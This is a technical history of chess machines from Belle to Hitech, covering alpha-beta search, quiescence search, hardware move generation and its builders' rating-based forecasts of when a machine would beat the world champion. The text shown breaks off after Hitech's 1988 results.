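# Special-purpose chess hardware from Belle to Deep Blue, and its builders' forecasts

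## How chess programs search, and why speed made them stronger

Special-purpose chess machines are computers with circuits that only play chess. Between the late 1970s and 1997, a few small teams in the United States built Belle at Bell Laboratories; Hitech, ChipTest and Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University; and Deep Blue at IBM. On 11 May 1997, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to Deep Blue when he resigned the last game. Several of the builders had predicted years earlier when a machine would beat the world champion in a match. They based their forecasts mostly on how many positions a machine could examine each second and how much earlier increases in that speed had improved play.

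All these machines take their basic design from Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, divides it into three parts. A move generator lists the moves available in a position. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. The search control takes the program from one position to the next and carries the scores back to the position on the board.

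Shannon gave a sample evaluation function, with White's advantage measured in pawns:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. If White has won a knight for two pawns, the score is +1, other things being equal. The king's value of 200 outweighs everything else combined, so the formula also covers checkmate. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates.

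### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

No machine can search every possible chess game to the end. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives about $10^{120}$ possible continuations. A machine that examined one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A program therefore stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side), scores the positions it has reached, and works backwards from those scores to choose a move.

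The rule for working backwards is minimax: at White's turn take the highest score, at Black's turn the lowest. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions as follows. (The nine scores are invented, but the three minima match those of a small tree that Shannon drew.)

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
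|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

Black will answer each move with the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +1, B −7 and C −6. White plays A. The +8 in the bottom row is no reason to play C, since Black would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program examines all three replies to A and finds that White can get at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 0, which is also below +1, so the program skips the rest of those too. It has examined five positions instead of nine. It never computes C's exact value, −6, because knowing that C is worth at most 0 is enough to reject it. Hsu's everyday example is a move that leaves the queen open to capture. That one refutation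 is enough to reject the move, so nobody needs to study the opponent's other replies. In deeper trees the program keeps a bound like White's +1 for each side, and the method is named after these two bounds, alpha and beta.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had taken the rows in the order B, C, A and each row from right to left, it would have found nothing to skip and examined all nine positions. For the best case there is an exact formula, which the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives it for a tree with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies. The smallest number of final positions is

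$$W^{\lceil D/2\rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2\rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. With W = 3 and D = 2 this comes to 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example.

Programs use several methods to order moves well. They try captures first, since a capture often refutes a bad move. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, and begin each round with the best line from the round before. Early experimenters were surprised to find that all these searches together often took less time than a single search to the full depth. Programs also keep a table of positions with the best move found in each, so they don't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

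Shannon had thought poorly of full-width, or brute-force, search, which examines every legal move to a set depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at an optimistic microsecond each. He recommended a selective program that would follow only forcing or promising lines. But alpha-beta pruning, which appeared several years after his paper, can cut the search at that depth to 53,999 final positions if every position has 30 moves and the moves are searched in perfect order. At Shannon's speed, that would take about a twentieth of a second. Selective programs also had a weakness that was hard to repair. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote Chess 4.5 at Northwestern University, warned in a passage quoted by Marsland that the search might exclude a key move near the root of the tree.

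### The price of one more ply

Pruning slows the growth of the tree but does not stop it. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the growth at roughly 38 times as many positions for each ply without pruning and six times with it. The two numbers belong together. In the best case the exponent in the formula is about half the depth, so each ply costs on average the square root of 38, a little over six. (It is an average because the smallest possible tree grows unevenly, by a large factor at one ply and by about two at the next.)

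A program that has to move within a fixed time therefore needs a machine about six times faster to search one ply deeper. Searching two plies deeper takes 36 times the speed, three takes 216 and four takes about 1,300. Whether faster hardware was worthwhile depended on how much each extra ply improved the program's play.

### Quiescence search and the horizon effect

Stopping a search at a fixed depth also causes errors. If the last ply is a queen capturing a queen, the evaluation function counts one side as a queen ahead, although the other side will recapture on the next move. Hsu and his Deep Thought colleagues give the example of an eight-ply search that ends just after the computer has won a knight for a pawn. The opponent can win the knight back at the ninth ply and stay a pawn ahead, yet the computer will play for this position.

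Shannon already wanted programs to evaluate only quiescent, or calm, positions. The usual way to do this is quiescence search, which in its simplest form follows only captures. When the regular search ends, the side to move can accept the current score or make a capture. If it captures, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until one side accepts the score or no captures remain.

Quiescence search strengthens a program for relatively little computation. According to Hsu, an early measurement found that a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Four extra plies can multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. A program with quiescence search usually spends at least half its time on it, so a fast chess machine has to generate captures quickly.

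Following captures alone does not solve the problem, which Berliner (1973) named the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Berliner (1974) worked through an example in *Chess as Problem Solving*. White has a bishop on a4, and any human player can tell that it is lost to Black's pawns, as ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* points out. The program searches three plies and then follows captures.

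The program first tries moving the bishop back one square. Black traps it by advancing a pawn, White makes some other move, and the capture search correctly finds that Black wins the bishop. The program then tries a pawn advance that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White now moves the bishop back, which uses up the three plies. Black can still trap the bishop with a pawn move, but the capture search leaves that move out because it captures nothing. Since no capture wins the bishop at once, the program scores the position as if White had saved the bishop and lost a pawn.

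On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program looks for something else to sacrifice, perhaps a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from a comfortable lead to a hopeless position. Searching deeper does not remove the fault, which reappears at the new depth limit. Marsland shows an eight-ply search that gives up four pawns, one after another, to "save" a queen that is lost anyway.

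Chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, and Berliner took this as a sign that the standard design was close to its limits. In his experience, a master had to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, while the best programs managed about five. Each additional ply multiplied the work by six, so searching nine more would have required a machine ten million times faster, which helps explain why he put his effort into programs with more chess knowledge and narrower searches. He was right about the horizon effect, but he underestimated how strong a program could become despite it, and evidence of that appeared within three years.

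### Rating points

The builders measured this progress on the rating scale used for human players. They had few chances to play strong humans, and Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers had to forecast their machines' strength on the human scale to prepare for those games. A rating is a number calculated from a player's results. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a gap of about 200 points gives expected scores of .76 and .24, so the stronger player should score about 7.6 points over ten games. At a gap of 350 points, the stronger player's expected score is .89 per game.

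In the United States, an average tournament player has a rating around 1500, an expert 2000 and a national master 2200. Below expert level, the US federation (USCF) sorts players into classes 200 points wide, with Class A starting at 1800, Class B at 1600 and Class C at 1400.

In a December 1988 message to AIList Digest, an electronic newsletter, Hsu wrote that American (USCF) ratings usually ran 70 to 100 points above international (FIDE) ratings. He put Kasparov at about 2760 FIDE, or 2830 to 2860 USCF. Comparing a machine's USCF rating with Kasparov's FIDE rating would therefore make the gap look up to 100 points smaller than it was.

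### Chess 4.5 on a faster computer

The evidence that speed makes chess programs stronger came from Slate and Atkin's Chess 4.5, which used full-width search and ran on general-purpose computers, machines that can run any program. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that Chess 4.5 reached Class A in 1976 on a Cyber 176, a Control Data supercomputer. On its usual machine, which was ten times slower, it played more than a full class lower.

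Tournament results suggest that faster hardware made chess programs stronger. Frey recounts in *CHESS 4.5* that Slate and Atkin's program entered the Class B section of a California tournament in July 1976. It was the version that had played in the 1975 computer championship, now running on a large Control Data Cyber 170 system. It beat all five of its opponents, who were rated from 1693 to 1784. The result surprised Slate and Atkin, who had thought of it as a Class C player, and one of the losers called it the "strongest 1572 player" he had ever seen. A real 1572 player would score at best about a third of a point per game against that field, and would win all five games fewer than once in 200 attempts. In February 1977 the program, running on a Cyber 176, won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong Class A players.

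The size of the jump is less certain. Before 1976 the program's only human opponent had been the international master David Levy, so its level on the slower computer was largely a matter of opinion. In one passage Frey says its authors placed it in Class C, and in another at about 1800. Still, "more than a class" is plausible, because a tenfold gain in speed adds about 1.3 plies to the search, and later measurements with Belle showed that each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points.

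### Why build circuits for chess

By 1978 the program's successor, Chess 4.7, examined about 3,600 positions per second on the Cyber 176. Searching one ply deeper in the same time would require about 22,000 positions per second, two plies about 130,000, and three nearly 780,000. The Cyber was already a supercomputer, so waiting for a faster one was a slow way to reach those speeds.

A chess program has no use for most of a general-purpose computer. To list a bishop's moves, Shannon's routine reads the next square along a diagonal, checks whether it is empty, records the move, and continues until it meets a piece or the edge of the board. It does the same for the other three diagonals, then for every other piece, and then checks whether each move is legal. Evaluation is a similar series of small counts and additions. An ordinary processor carries out these steps one after another, whereas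 a circuit can do many of them at once. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what Deep Blue's chip did for one position in about ten clock cycles. The ratio does not apply to the early machines, because the chip's evaluation function was far more elaborate than any from the 1970s. But special-purpose hardware helped them for the same reason, which is that a chess program repeats a few simple operations millions of times for every move it plays.

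In 1950, Shannon wrote that one would ideally replace the arithmetic part of the computer with a "chess organ" built for chess calculations, which would be much faster. He set the idea aside because computers cost too much. In the 1970s several groups took it up, among them Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Shannon's former employer, Bell Laboratories.

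## Belle and the first measurement of what extra speed buys

Another group, John Moussouris, Jack Holloway and Richard Greenblatt, built CHEOPS at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They started from Edward Fredkin's design for an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, CHEOPS ran a brute-force version of Greenblatt's program Mac Hack but never played in a computer tournament. Belle was the first machine with chess circuits to win such a tournament.

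Belle began as a chess program that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, started writing in the summer of 1972 for the PDP-11 minicomputer. His first tournaments encouraged him to rely on full-width search. His colleague Joe Condon then built circuits to replace parts of the program, starting with the move generator.

### Three generations

Condon's first move generator, from 1976, worked through the board one step at a time, much as software would. A six-bit register, just large enough to number the 64 squares, went through them until it reached a piece belonging to the side to move. A counter then supplied the offsets by which that piece could move, such as two squares sideways for a rook, or two sideways and two up for a bishop. The generator added the offset to the starting square to get the destination. A test circuit checked the move against the board and, if the piece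 could make it, passed it to the PDP-11, which did everything else.

The second Belle, finished in 1978, had circuits for evaluation and for the table of positions already searched. Its move generator stored its own moves instead of passing each one to the program. The PDP-11 now only directed these devices and ran the alpha-beta search. This Belle examined about 5,000 positions per second, somewhat more than Chess 4.7 did on its supercomputer. Belle won all four of its games at the 1978 North American computer championship, including one against Chess 4.7.

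The third Belle, finished in 1980, was much faster because its move generator worked on all 64 squares at once and the search no longer ran as ordinary software. It examined 100,000 to 200,000 positions per second, depending on the stage of the game. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives its speed as 160,000 and its cost as $17,000, which presumably covers the parts but not the time of two Bell Labs researchers.

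Going from 5,000 to 160,000 positions per second is a 32-fold increase, which adds about 1.9 plies if each additional ply multiplies the work by six. This is consistent with Thompson's recollection in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005) that Belle searched "8 full plies easily" and that "the other one", apparently the earlier machine, probably searched six.

The depth also fits the size of the tree. At three minutes per move, the third Belle could examine about 29 million positions. An eight-ply search with 38 moves in each position has to reach at least 4.2 million final positions, even if the moves are perfectly ordered. Allowing for the extra work of quiescence search, Belle could handle roughly two to three times this minimum, which leaves room for imperfect ordering.

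### How the move generator found a move

Each square of the third Belle's electronic board had a transmitter and a receiver. The transmitter stored the type and colour of the piece on its square and sent signals to the squares that piece attacked. The receiver detected signals from other pieces. Deep Blue's chips later used the same basic method, which Hsu describes as two cycles, find-victim and find-attacker.

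In an example position, White is to move and has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a knight on c3 and a pawn on e4. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5 and a bishop on b5.

In the find-victim cycle, all four white pieces send out attack signals at the same time. The pawn's signals go diagonally forward to d5 and f5, and the knight's go to the squares it can jump to, including b5 and d5. Empty squares pass on signals from rooks, bishops and queens, so the rook's signal travels up the file through d2, d3 and d4 and stops at the queen on d5. The receivers at d5 and b5 detect that White is attacking the pieces there, and each sends out a priority based on the value of its piece. The queen ranks highest, followed by rook, bishop, knight, pawn and empty square. A network of circuits compares the priorities from the whole board, a step Hsu calls a vote, and selects the queen on d5. If two pieces of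 the same type are under attack, a fixed order of squares breaks the tie.

The machine has found a piece to capture, the queen, and must now find a piece to capture it with. In the find-attacker cycle, the queen's square sends out signals as if it held a piece that could move in every way, but in reverse. The signals travel along the file, the rank, the diagonals and the knight's jumps. A receiver responds only if the signal matches the white piece on its square. A signal that arrives along the file matches the rook on d1, for example, but would not match a bishop there. The pawn, the knight and the rook all respond. This time the least valuable piece has the highest priority, so the first move is pawn takes queen.

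Belle then plays that move on its internal board and searches Black's replies, which may take thousands of positions, before it returns to try another move for White. The same 64 circuits generate the moves for all those positions, so Belle needs a record of the moves it has already tried in the original one. It keeps this record in the disable stack, a memory with a separate layer for each ply of the line it is searching. Hsu estimates that such a stack needs at least 64 layers.

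The disable stack works as a mask. After pawn takes queen, it switches off the pawn's square for the next find-attacker cycle, so the knight wins. Then it switches off the knight as well, and the rook wins. When no attackers of the queen are left, Belle masks the queen's square as a victim and makes all the white pieces available again. The order of moves is:

| Request | Victim | Attacker | What the mask excludes afterwards |
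|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen on d5 | Pawn on e4 | The pawn, as an attacker of the queen |
| 2 | Queen on d5 | Knight on c3 | The pawn and the knight, as attackers of the queen |
| 3 | Queen on d5 | Rook on d1 | The queen, as a victim |
| 4 | Bishop on b5 | Knight on c3 | The queen and the bishop, as victims |
| 5 onwards | Empty squares | Each piece that can reach them | Each empty square once its moves run out |

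The knight appears twice, so the machine has to clear its record of used attackers whenever it turns to a new victim. Hsu describes Belle's mask as two bits for each square, one for attackers and one for victims. A single bit would also work, because a square cannot hold both a white attacker and a black victim. Tiny Tapeout's *Chess*, a recent hobbyist copy of Belle's move generator, uses one bit per square and has a command that switches all the friendly pieces back on.

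After the four captures, Belle generates the 18 moves to empty squares. One of these, king to f1, is illegal because it puts the king on the black bishop's diagonal. The generator produces it anyway. When Belle starts on Black's replies, the find-victim cycle shows that Black could capture the king, and the search rejects White's move. Checking legality this way adds almost no work, since Belle has to run that cycle anyway. Separate circuits handle castling and en passant captures.

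### Why this order suits alpha-beta

A full-width search tries every move, so it spends most of its time on bad ones, and alpha-beta pruning depends on refuting them quickly. Hsu reports that in a typical 12-ply brute-force search, 60 to 90 percent of the positions are out of balance by more than a pawn. Often one side has just left a piece open to capture, so a move generator that starts with the most valuable capture will often find a refutation on its first try.

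Choosing the least valuable attacker helps for a similar reason. Suppose Black also had a rook on d8 defending the queen. Black could win back only a pawn if White's pawn took the queen, but a rook if White's rook took it. Belle doesn't need to check whether the queen is defended, because the pawn capture is the safer one to try first either way.

This ordering is only a rule of thumb, and it is sometimes wrong. For example, it puts a queen's capture of a well-defended pawn ahead of every quiet move, even though that capture usually loses the queen. But Belle needs very little time to apply the rule. A program normally has to list and sort all its moves to get them in this order, and that work is wasted if the first move already refutes the opponent's play. Belle's circuits instead process all the moves in parallel and output just one.

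The same order suits quiescence search because captures come before all other moves, so Belle can stop as soon as the highest-ranking victim left is an empty square.

### Evaluation, search and memory

In the third Belle, three custom circuit boards generated moves and four evaluated positions. Material counted most in the evaluation, but 64 other circuits determined which side controlled each square, and more circuits assessed pawn structure. Shannon's sample formula had included similar terms.

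Alpha-beta now ran in microcode, the low-level instructions that control a machine's circuits directly. The microcode signaled the move generator to supply moves, read the scores from the evaluation boards, and controlled when the search went deeper or turned back. An ordinary host computer, an LSI-11 (a small version of the PDP-11), still directed the chess circuits.

Belle's one-megabyte transposition memory held the table of positions already searched. Moving this table into hardware mattered more as the other parts got faster. At 160,000 positions per second, Belle had about six microseconds for each position, so even a short lookup through the host's software would have slowed the whole machine.

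### World champion and national master

Belle won the 1980 world computer championship in Linz, Austria. It tied with the program CHAOS after four rounds, with three and a half points each, and won the play-off. At the 1982 North American championship, it defeated Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer.

*Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988), first published in 1982, reported that Belle had also consistently achieved master performance ratings against people. A performance rating is the rating implied by a player's results in one event. But in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, a November 1981 message to an online chess newsgroup, mclure (1981) called Belle and Cray Blitz "just barely masters" and doubted that they would remain so once human masters studied their games.

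Accounts give different years for Belle's official master rating. Hsu and colleagues date it to 1982 and call Belle the first computer to reach master level, which won it the first $5,000 Fredkin Intermediate Prize. Others give 1983. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz with Albert Gower, recalled in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle* that Belle received its master certificate at the 1983 world computer championship in New York. He said the certificate required a rating of at least 2200 based on 24 or more games. The simplest explanation is that Belle was playing at master level by 1982 and completed the formalities in 1983. Belle also scored 8.5 points in 12 games at the 1983 US Open, for a performance rating of 2363.

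The requirement of 24 games may also explain a disagreement about which machine first earned a master rating. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides by Regan, lists Cray Blitz as the first, in 1981, with Belle soon after. In another forum thread, *Silly question*, Hyatt recalled a rating of 2254 for Cray Blitz in 1981 and about 2208 for Belle. But he credited Belle with the first official master rating, because Cray Blitz was still about five rated games short in 1983.

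Hyatt estimated Belle's rating at 2208; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), where one of Cray Blitz's programmers worked, gave 2250; and Thompson guessed 2300. Thompson said he had never tried to raise the rating, for instance by preparing for particular opponents. By his measurements, the spread of about 90 points corresponds to less than half a ply of search depth.

Belle lost its world title at the New York championship in 1983, finishing sixth although it had started as the favourite.

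### Belle against itself

Thompson found a cleaner way to measure the effect of speed than relying on Chess 4.5's few tournament results. He played Belle against a copy of itself that differed only in search depth, so any difference in the results had to come from depth or chance. In a chess newsgroup exchange (Arsenault and Heinz, 1999), Ernst Heinz, who wrote a survey of such experiments, credits Thompson with pioneering them in 1982.

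In the first experiment, each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, from three plies against four up to eight against nine. The three-ply Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which in turn scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. On the usual conversion from scores to ratings, these results correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points.

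Twenty games are too few to measure a gap precisely. If there were no draws, chance alone would typically move either result by 90 to 100 points, so the difference between 240 and 170 could easily be due to chance. In Thompson's larger second experiment, six versions, searching from four to nine plies, each played 20 games against every other version. Each version played 100 of the 300 games, which reduces the typical error in its rating to about 35 points.

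Hsu and colleagues summarise the outcome as a gain of about 200 rating points per extra ply at the shallower depths, which began to taper off seriously past eight plies. Thompson's own results suggest an earlier and more gradual decline. He compared them with the computer scientist Monroe Newborn's suggestion that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, a ply should then add about 250 points. Belle matched this prediction between four and six plies and fell short at greater depths.

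A builder needs to know what a faster machine is worth, and for that the gain per ply has to be converted into a gain per doubling of speed. The sixfold gain in speed needed for one more ply is about 2.6 doublings:

$$\frac{200}{\log_2 6} \approx \frac{200}{2.585} \approx 77 \text{ points per doubling}$$

Hsu and colleagues, using the same 200 points per ply and the same factor of six, wrote that doubling the speed was worth "close to 100" points. Those figures give about 77. A hundred points per doubling fits a gain of 250 points per ply, as in Newborn's rule, so they may have combined figures from two versions of the rule. The difference hardly matters for one doubling, but it adds up. One of Hsu's original goals for Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. That is about ten doublings, worth some 770 points at the lower figure and nearly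 1,000 at the higher.

The rule also depended on the program and the level of play. Jim Gillogly had written TECH, a much weaker brute-force program, at Carnegie Mellon. In *Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) recalled that TECH gained about 80 rating points when its thinking time rose from 120 to 150 minutes per 50 moves, and another 80 when it rose from 150 to 180. That is roughly 270 points per doubling, far more than Belle gained. Gillogly gave these figures from memory for a program rated below 1400, and he expected the gains to shrink a few rating classes higher.

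### Whether the gains really tapered off

The decline in gains at greater search depths mattered more for future machines than the rule did. Belle already searched eight plies, so if the gains faded beyond that depth, a machine a thousand times faster would be only moderately stronger, and building one would be hard to justify.

The faster chess machines that appeared later in the 1980s did not show the taper. Hsu and colleagues report that matches against other machines and people confirmed Thompson's basic slope. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed.

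They were unsure why, but suggested three possible reasons. Belle's design may have suited its speed, whereas the later machines were built to search faster. The top programs of the late 1980s were also partly selective, following some lines much further than others, so an extra ply of regular search was no longer equivalent to an extra ply in Belle. A deep search may also need different chess knowledge in its evaluation function. If so, Thompson's result was valid for Belle but did not apply to every fast machine. His experiment changed only the search depth, which is a good way to isolate one cause, but a team building a faster machine would normally improve the rest of it too.

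The measurements also stopped while the curve of rating against search depth was still in its steep part, Thompson said in the 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum, so one could not really tell where it flattened out. A nine-ply game took about six times as long as an eight-ply game, so at Belle's speed a nine-ply search would have taken nearly 20 minutes per move, and a ten-ply search nearly two hours. Each rating had a typical error of about 35 points, so even a drop of 50 points from one ply to the next could have been chance.

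Modern programs gain about 50 points from each extra ply, according to one reply in a later forum thread, *Computer Chess Strength*. But they search so selectively that an extra ply often takes less than twice the time, compared with six times for Belle. The gain per doubling of speed therefore differs much less between Belle and modern programs than the gain per ply does.

### Thompson's expectations for the world title

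Neither Thompson nor Condon seems to have published a date for a machine beating the world champion. The one second-hand report comes from mclure, who wrote in his message of 25 November 1981 that Thompson expected a computer world champion in 25 to 30 years, or between 2006 and 2011. Mclure's own range was 25 to 40 years. He thought such a machine would combine Belle's kind of search with a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns, which it would use to trim the search tree and look much deeper.

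The same message cites Thompson's view that brute force might have "recently hit a brick wall" in playing strength. A month later, Gillogly compared two estimates of how deep such a search could go. He had calculated about 13 plies for TECH, using some 400,000 processors in parallel, and recalled that the speed of light would become an obstacle beyond that. He thought this was probably similar to "Ken Thompson's 11 ply", because Belle did more work on each final position.

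Thompson later said he had roughly calculated in the early 1980s that world-class play would require searching 12 or 13 plies deep. He said a machine at that depth would compete for the title but might not win it. Reaching it from Belle's eight plies would have required 1,300 to 7,800 times Belle's speed, or roughly 200 million to 1.2 billion positions per second. If each extra ply had kept adding 200 points, Belle would have surpassed every human player before reaching that depth, so Thompson seems to have assumed that the gain per ply would shrink somewhat.

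The calculation is compatible with the date in mclure's message. Reaching 13 plies takes about 13 doublings of speed, which would take about 26 years from 1981 if speed doubled every two years. But mclure does not report how Thompson arrived at his date, so the agreement may be a coincidence. And if Thompson thought that 11 plies was the practical limit, he had reason to doubt that speed alone would be enough. His figure of 12 or 13 plies also comes from a 2005 interview, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a regular search of about 12 plies, so hindsight may have influenced it. The 1981 message is second-hand, but it is better evidence of what he expected at the time.

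## Hitech and Hans Berliner's two forecasts

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University was more willing than Thompson to predict the year a computer would defeat the world champion, and in 1988 he named two different years within a few months. Berliner had described the horizon effect in 1973 and was himself a world champion in correspondence chess, which is played by post. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess* (2017), his backgammon program beat the reigning world champion in 1979, the first time a program had beaten a world champion at any game.

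Berliner's chess machine Hitech began playing in 1985. It used full-width search, as Belle did, although in the early 1970s Berliner had expected little further progress from that method. Hitech differed from Belle in how it generated moves and in how much its evaluation function took into account.

### One chip for each square

Carl Ebeling, then a doctoral student, designed and built Hitech's circuits and described them in his thesis, *All the Right Moves*. The move generator had 64 VLSI chips, one for each square of the board. Each chip computed the moves that ended on its square.

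To do this, a chip needs to store only the contents of the squares from which a piece could reach its own. For d5, these are the 35 other squares on its file, rank and two diagonals or a knight's jump away. For a corner square there are 23. (Castling and en passant captures need a little more.) The average is 28, so the chips together hold many copies of each square's contents. Don Beal, in a review of *All the Right Moves*, noted this redundancy as a drawback of working in parallel. But every chip had the information it needed, and after each move the machine had to update only the squares that had changed.

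In the position used earlier to explain Belle, the d5 chip finds three captures of Black's queen, by pawn, knight and rook, and ranks pawn takes queen first. At the same time, the b5 chip finds knight takes bishop, and the chips for empty squares find the quiet moves. Arbitration circuits then compare the best move from each chip and pick pawn takes queen, a choice that took Belle two cycles.

Much of the circuitry on the chips put the moves in a good order. Belle's ordering ignored defenders, but a chip that stores everything bearing on its square has the information to determine whether a piece there is defended. If Black had a rook on d8, for example, the d5 chip would register it on the same file as the queen.

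Hitech was about as fast as Belle, though sources disagree about its exact speed. Chessprogramming wiki's *HiTech* quotes Berliner's own figure from 1987, about 175,000 positions per second. Time's *In Chicago*, a 1988 tournament report, gives 160,000, and the Standard-Examiner's *Hitech doesn't throw any tantrums on chess plays* (1988) gives 140,000. The lowest figure is 120,000, in a 1995 description on the tournament site of the ICGA, the computer games association, and the highest is 200,000, in a photo caption from the Computer History Museum. A chess machine's speed varies with the position, which may account for some of the spread. Even the difference between 120,000 and 200,000 hardly matters for playing strength, since it is worth less than 60 rating points according to measurements made with Belle.

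The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the work on Hitech, and an Air Force laboratory monitored the contract, according to a note in Berliner (1987), a paper on the machine's development.

### Chess knowledge in circuits

Hitech divided its chess knowledge between its host, a Sun workstation, and the special circuits. The host ran a program called the oracle. Before each search, the oracle examined the position on the board and chose the weights for the evaluation function. It ran only once per move, so it could be as elaborate as Berliner liked. The circuits then had to apply those weights to every position in the search, about 30 million in three minutes. Ebeling therefore simplified each term of the evaluation until affordable hardware could compute it in a single machine cycle.

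Hitech's pattern recognisers were circuits that detected particular arrangements of pieces and adjusted the score accordingly. In an ordinary program, each new piece of chess knowledge slows the search. Hitech's recognisers worked in parallel, so adding another took more circuitry but very little extra time. Many could also update a stored result instead of recalculating it for each position. For instance, a recogniser could detect isolated pawns by keeping a count of the pawns on each file and changing it when a pawn changed file or left the board.

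The weights suited the position at the start of the search, but not always the positions reached later in it. If the players exchange queens halfway through a line, a king that needed shelter may now belong in the centre, but the evaluation still rewards shelter. According to Beal, such errors were rare or small enough to accept.

Berliner gave the pattern recognisers most of the credit for Hitech's success, and in 1987 he thought the team had barely begun to exploit them. According to Ebeling's thesis, Hitech had gained 150 rating points since its first games from knowledge of pawn structure and 200 from other chess knowledge. The team estimated that the machine would have had to be about 128 times faster to gain those 350 points from speed alone. Ebeling concluded that for Hitech, at least, the way forward was more knowledge, although a minor redesign with newer parts could have made it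 five times faster.

The figure of 128 depends heavily on how many rating points the team expected from each doubling of speed. A 128-fold increase is seven doublings, so they were counting on only 50 points per doubling. Thompson's experiments with Belle imply 77 points per doubling, and at that rate a gain of 350 points would require a machine about 23 times faster. At 100 points per doubling, the machine would need to be only about 11 times faster. These are still large increases, but a team with a new kind of chip might reasonably hope to achieve them.

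Feng-hsiung Hsu, whose team at Carnegie Mellon was following that route with Deep Thought, argued the point with Berliner in public. In a newsgroup message, *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, Berliner (1990) wrote that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 with no increase in speed. Hsu replied that 2413 was roughly what one would expect from Hitech's speed alone, and that Deep Thought might play no better if it ran as slowly. Berliner answered that commercial microcomputers were at least ten times slower than Hitech, and that they were doing better than the rating of around 2100 they should have had if only speed counted.

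Hsu agreed about the microcomputers. He estimated that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the university machines would be at the same speed, because they had something that both Hitech and Deep Thought lacked. He was conceding that a program's quality can be worth as much as a large gain in speed, though he was not crediting Hitech's knowledge.

A comparison with Belle supports Berliner. He put Belle's best rating at 2203, some 200 points below Hitech's, and faster circuits cannot explain the difference because the two machines searched at about the same speed. The pattern recognisers did not account for all of the gap. Murray Campbell had also given Hitech singular extensions, which search further where one move is clearly better than all the others, and Thompson had never tried to raise Belle's rating.

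### From 2233 to 2405

Hitech set a record for computers in October 1985 with a US federation rating of 2233. Berliner's AI Magazine article *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988) reported its progress up to the following ratings in July 1988. The first and last figures come from his newsgroup message.

| Date | Rating | Gain since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| First games, 1985 | 2150 | |
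| October 1985 | 2233 | 83 |
| December 1985 | 2301 | 68 |
| July 1986 | 2359 | 58 |
| July 1988 | 2405 | 46 |
| May 1990 | 2413 | 8 |

Berliner attributed much of the early rise to opponents who threw away winning positions because they did not take the machine seriously. But by 1988, about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and most of the others came prepared. Some told Berliner that they had collected and studied every Hitech game they could find. The team had also lost about a year to rebuilding and debugging the pattern recognisers.

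Hitech's rating of 2405 followed its win at the Pennsylvania State Championship on 23 and 24 July 1988, where it scored 4.5 points out of 5. In the last round it beat Ed Formanek, an international master rated 2485. Berliner calculated the new rating himself, and the federation still had to confirm it. The rating made Hitech the first computer to pass 2400, the threshold for a senior master.

In 48 rated games from August 1987 onwards, Hitech outscored masters but was a long way from competing with the best players. It scored 15 out of 15 against players below master level, 14.5 out of 21 against masters and 3 out of 4 against senior masters, but only 1 out of 8 against players from the top 50 in the United States. On the usual conversion, that last score is typical of a player rated about 330 points below the opposition, though eight games give only a rough figure.

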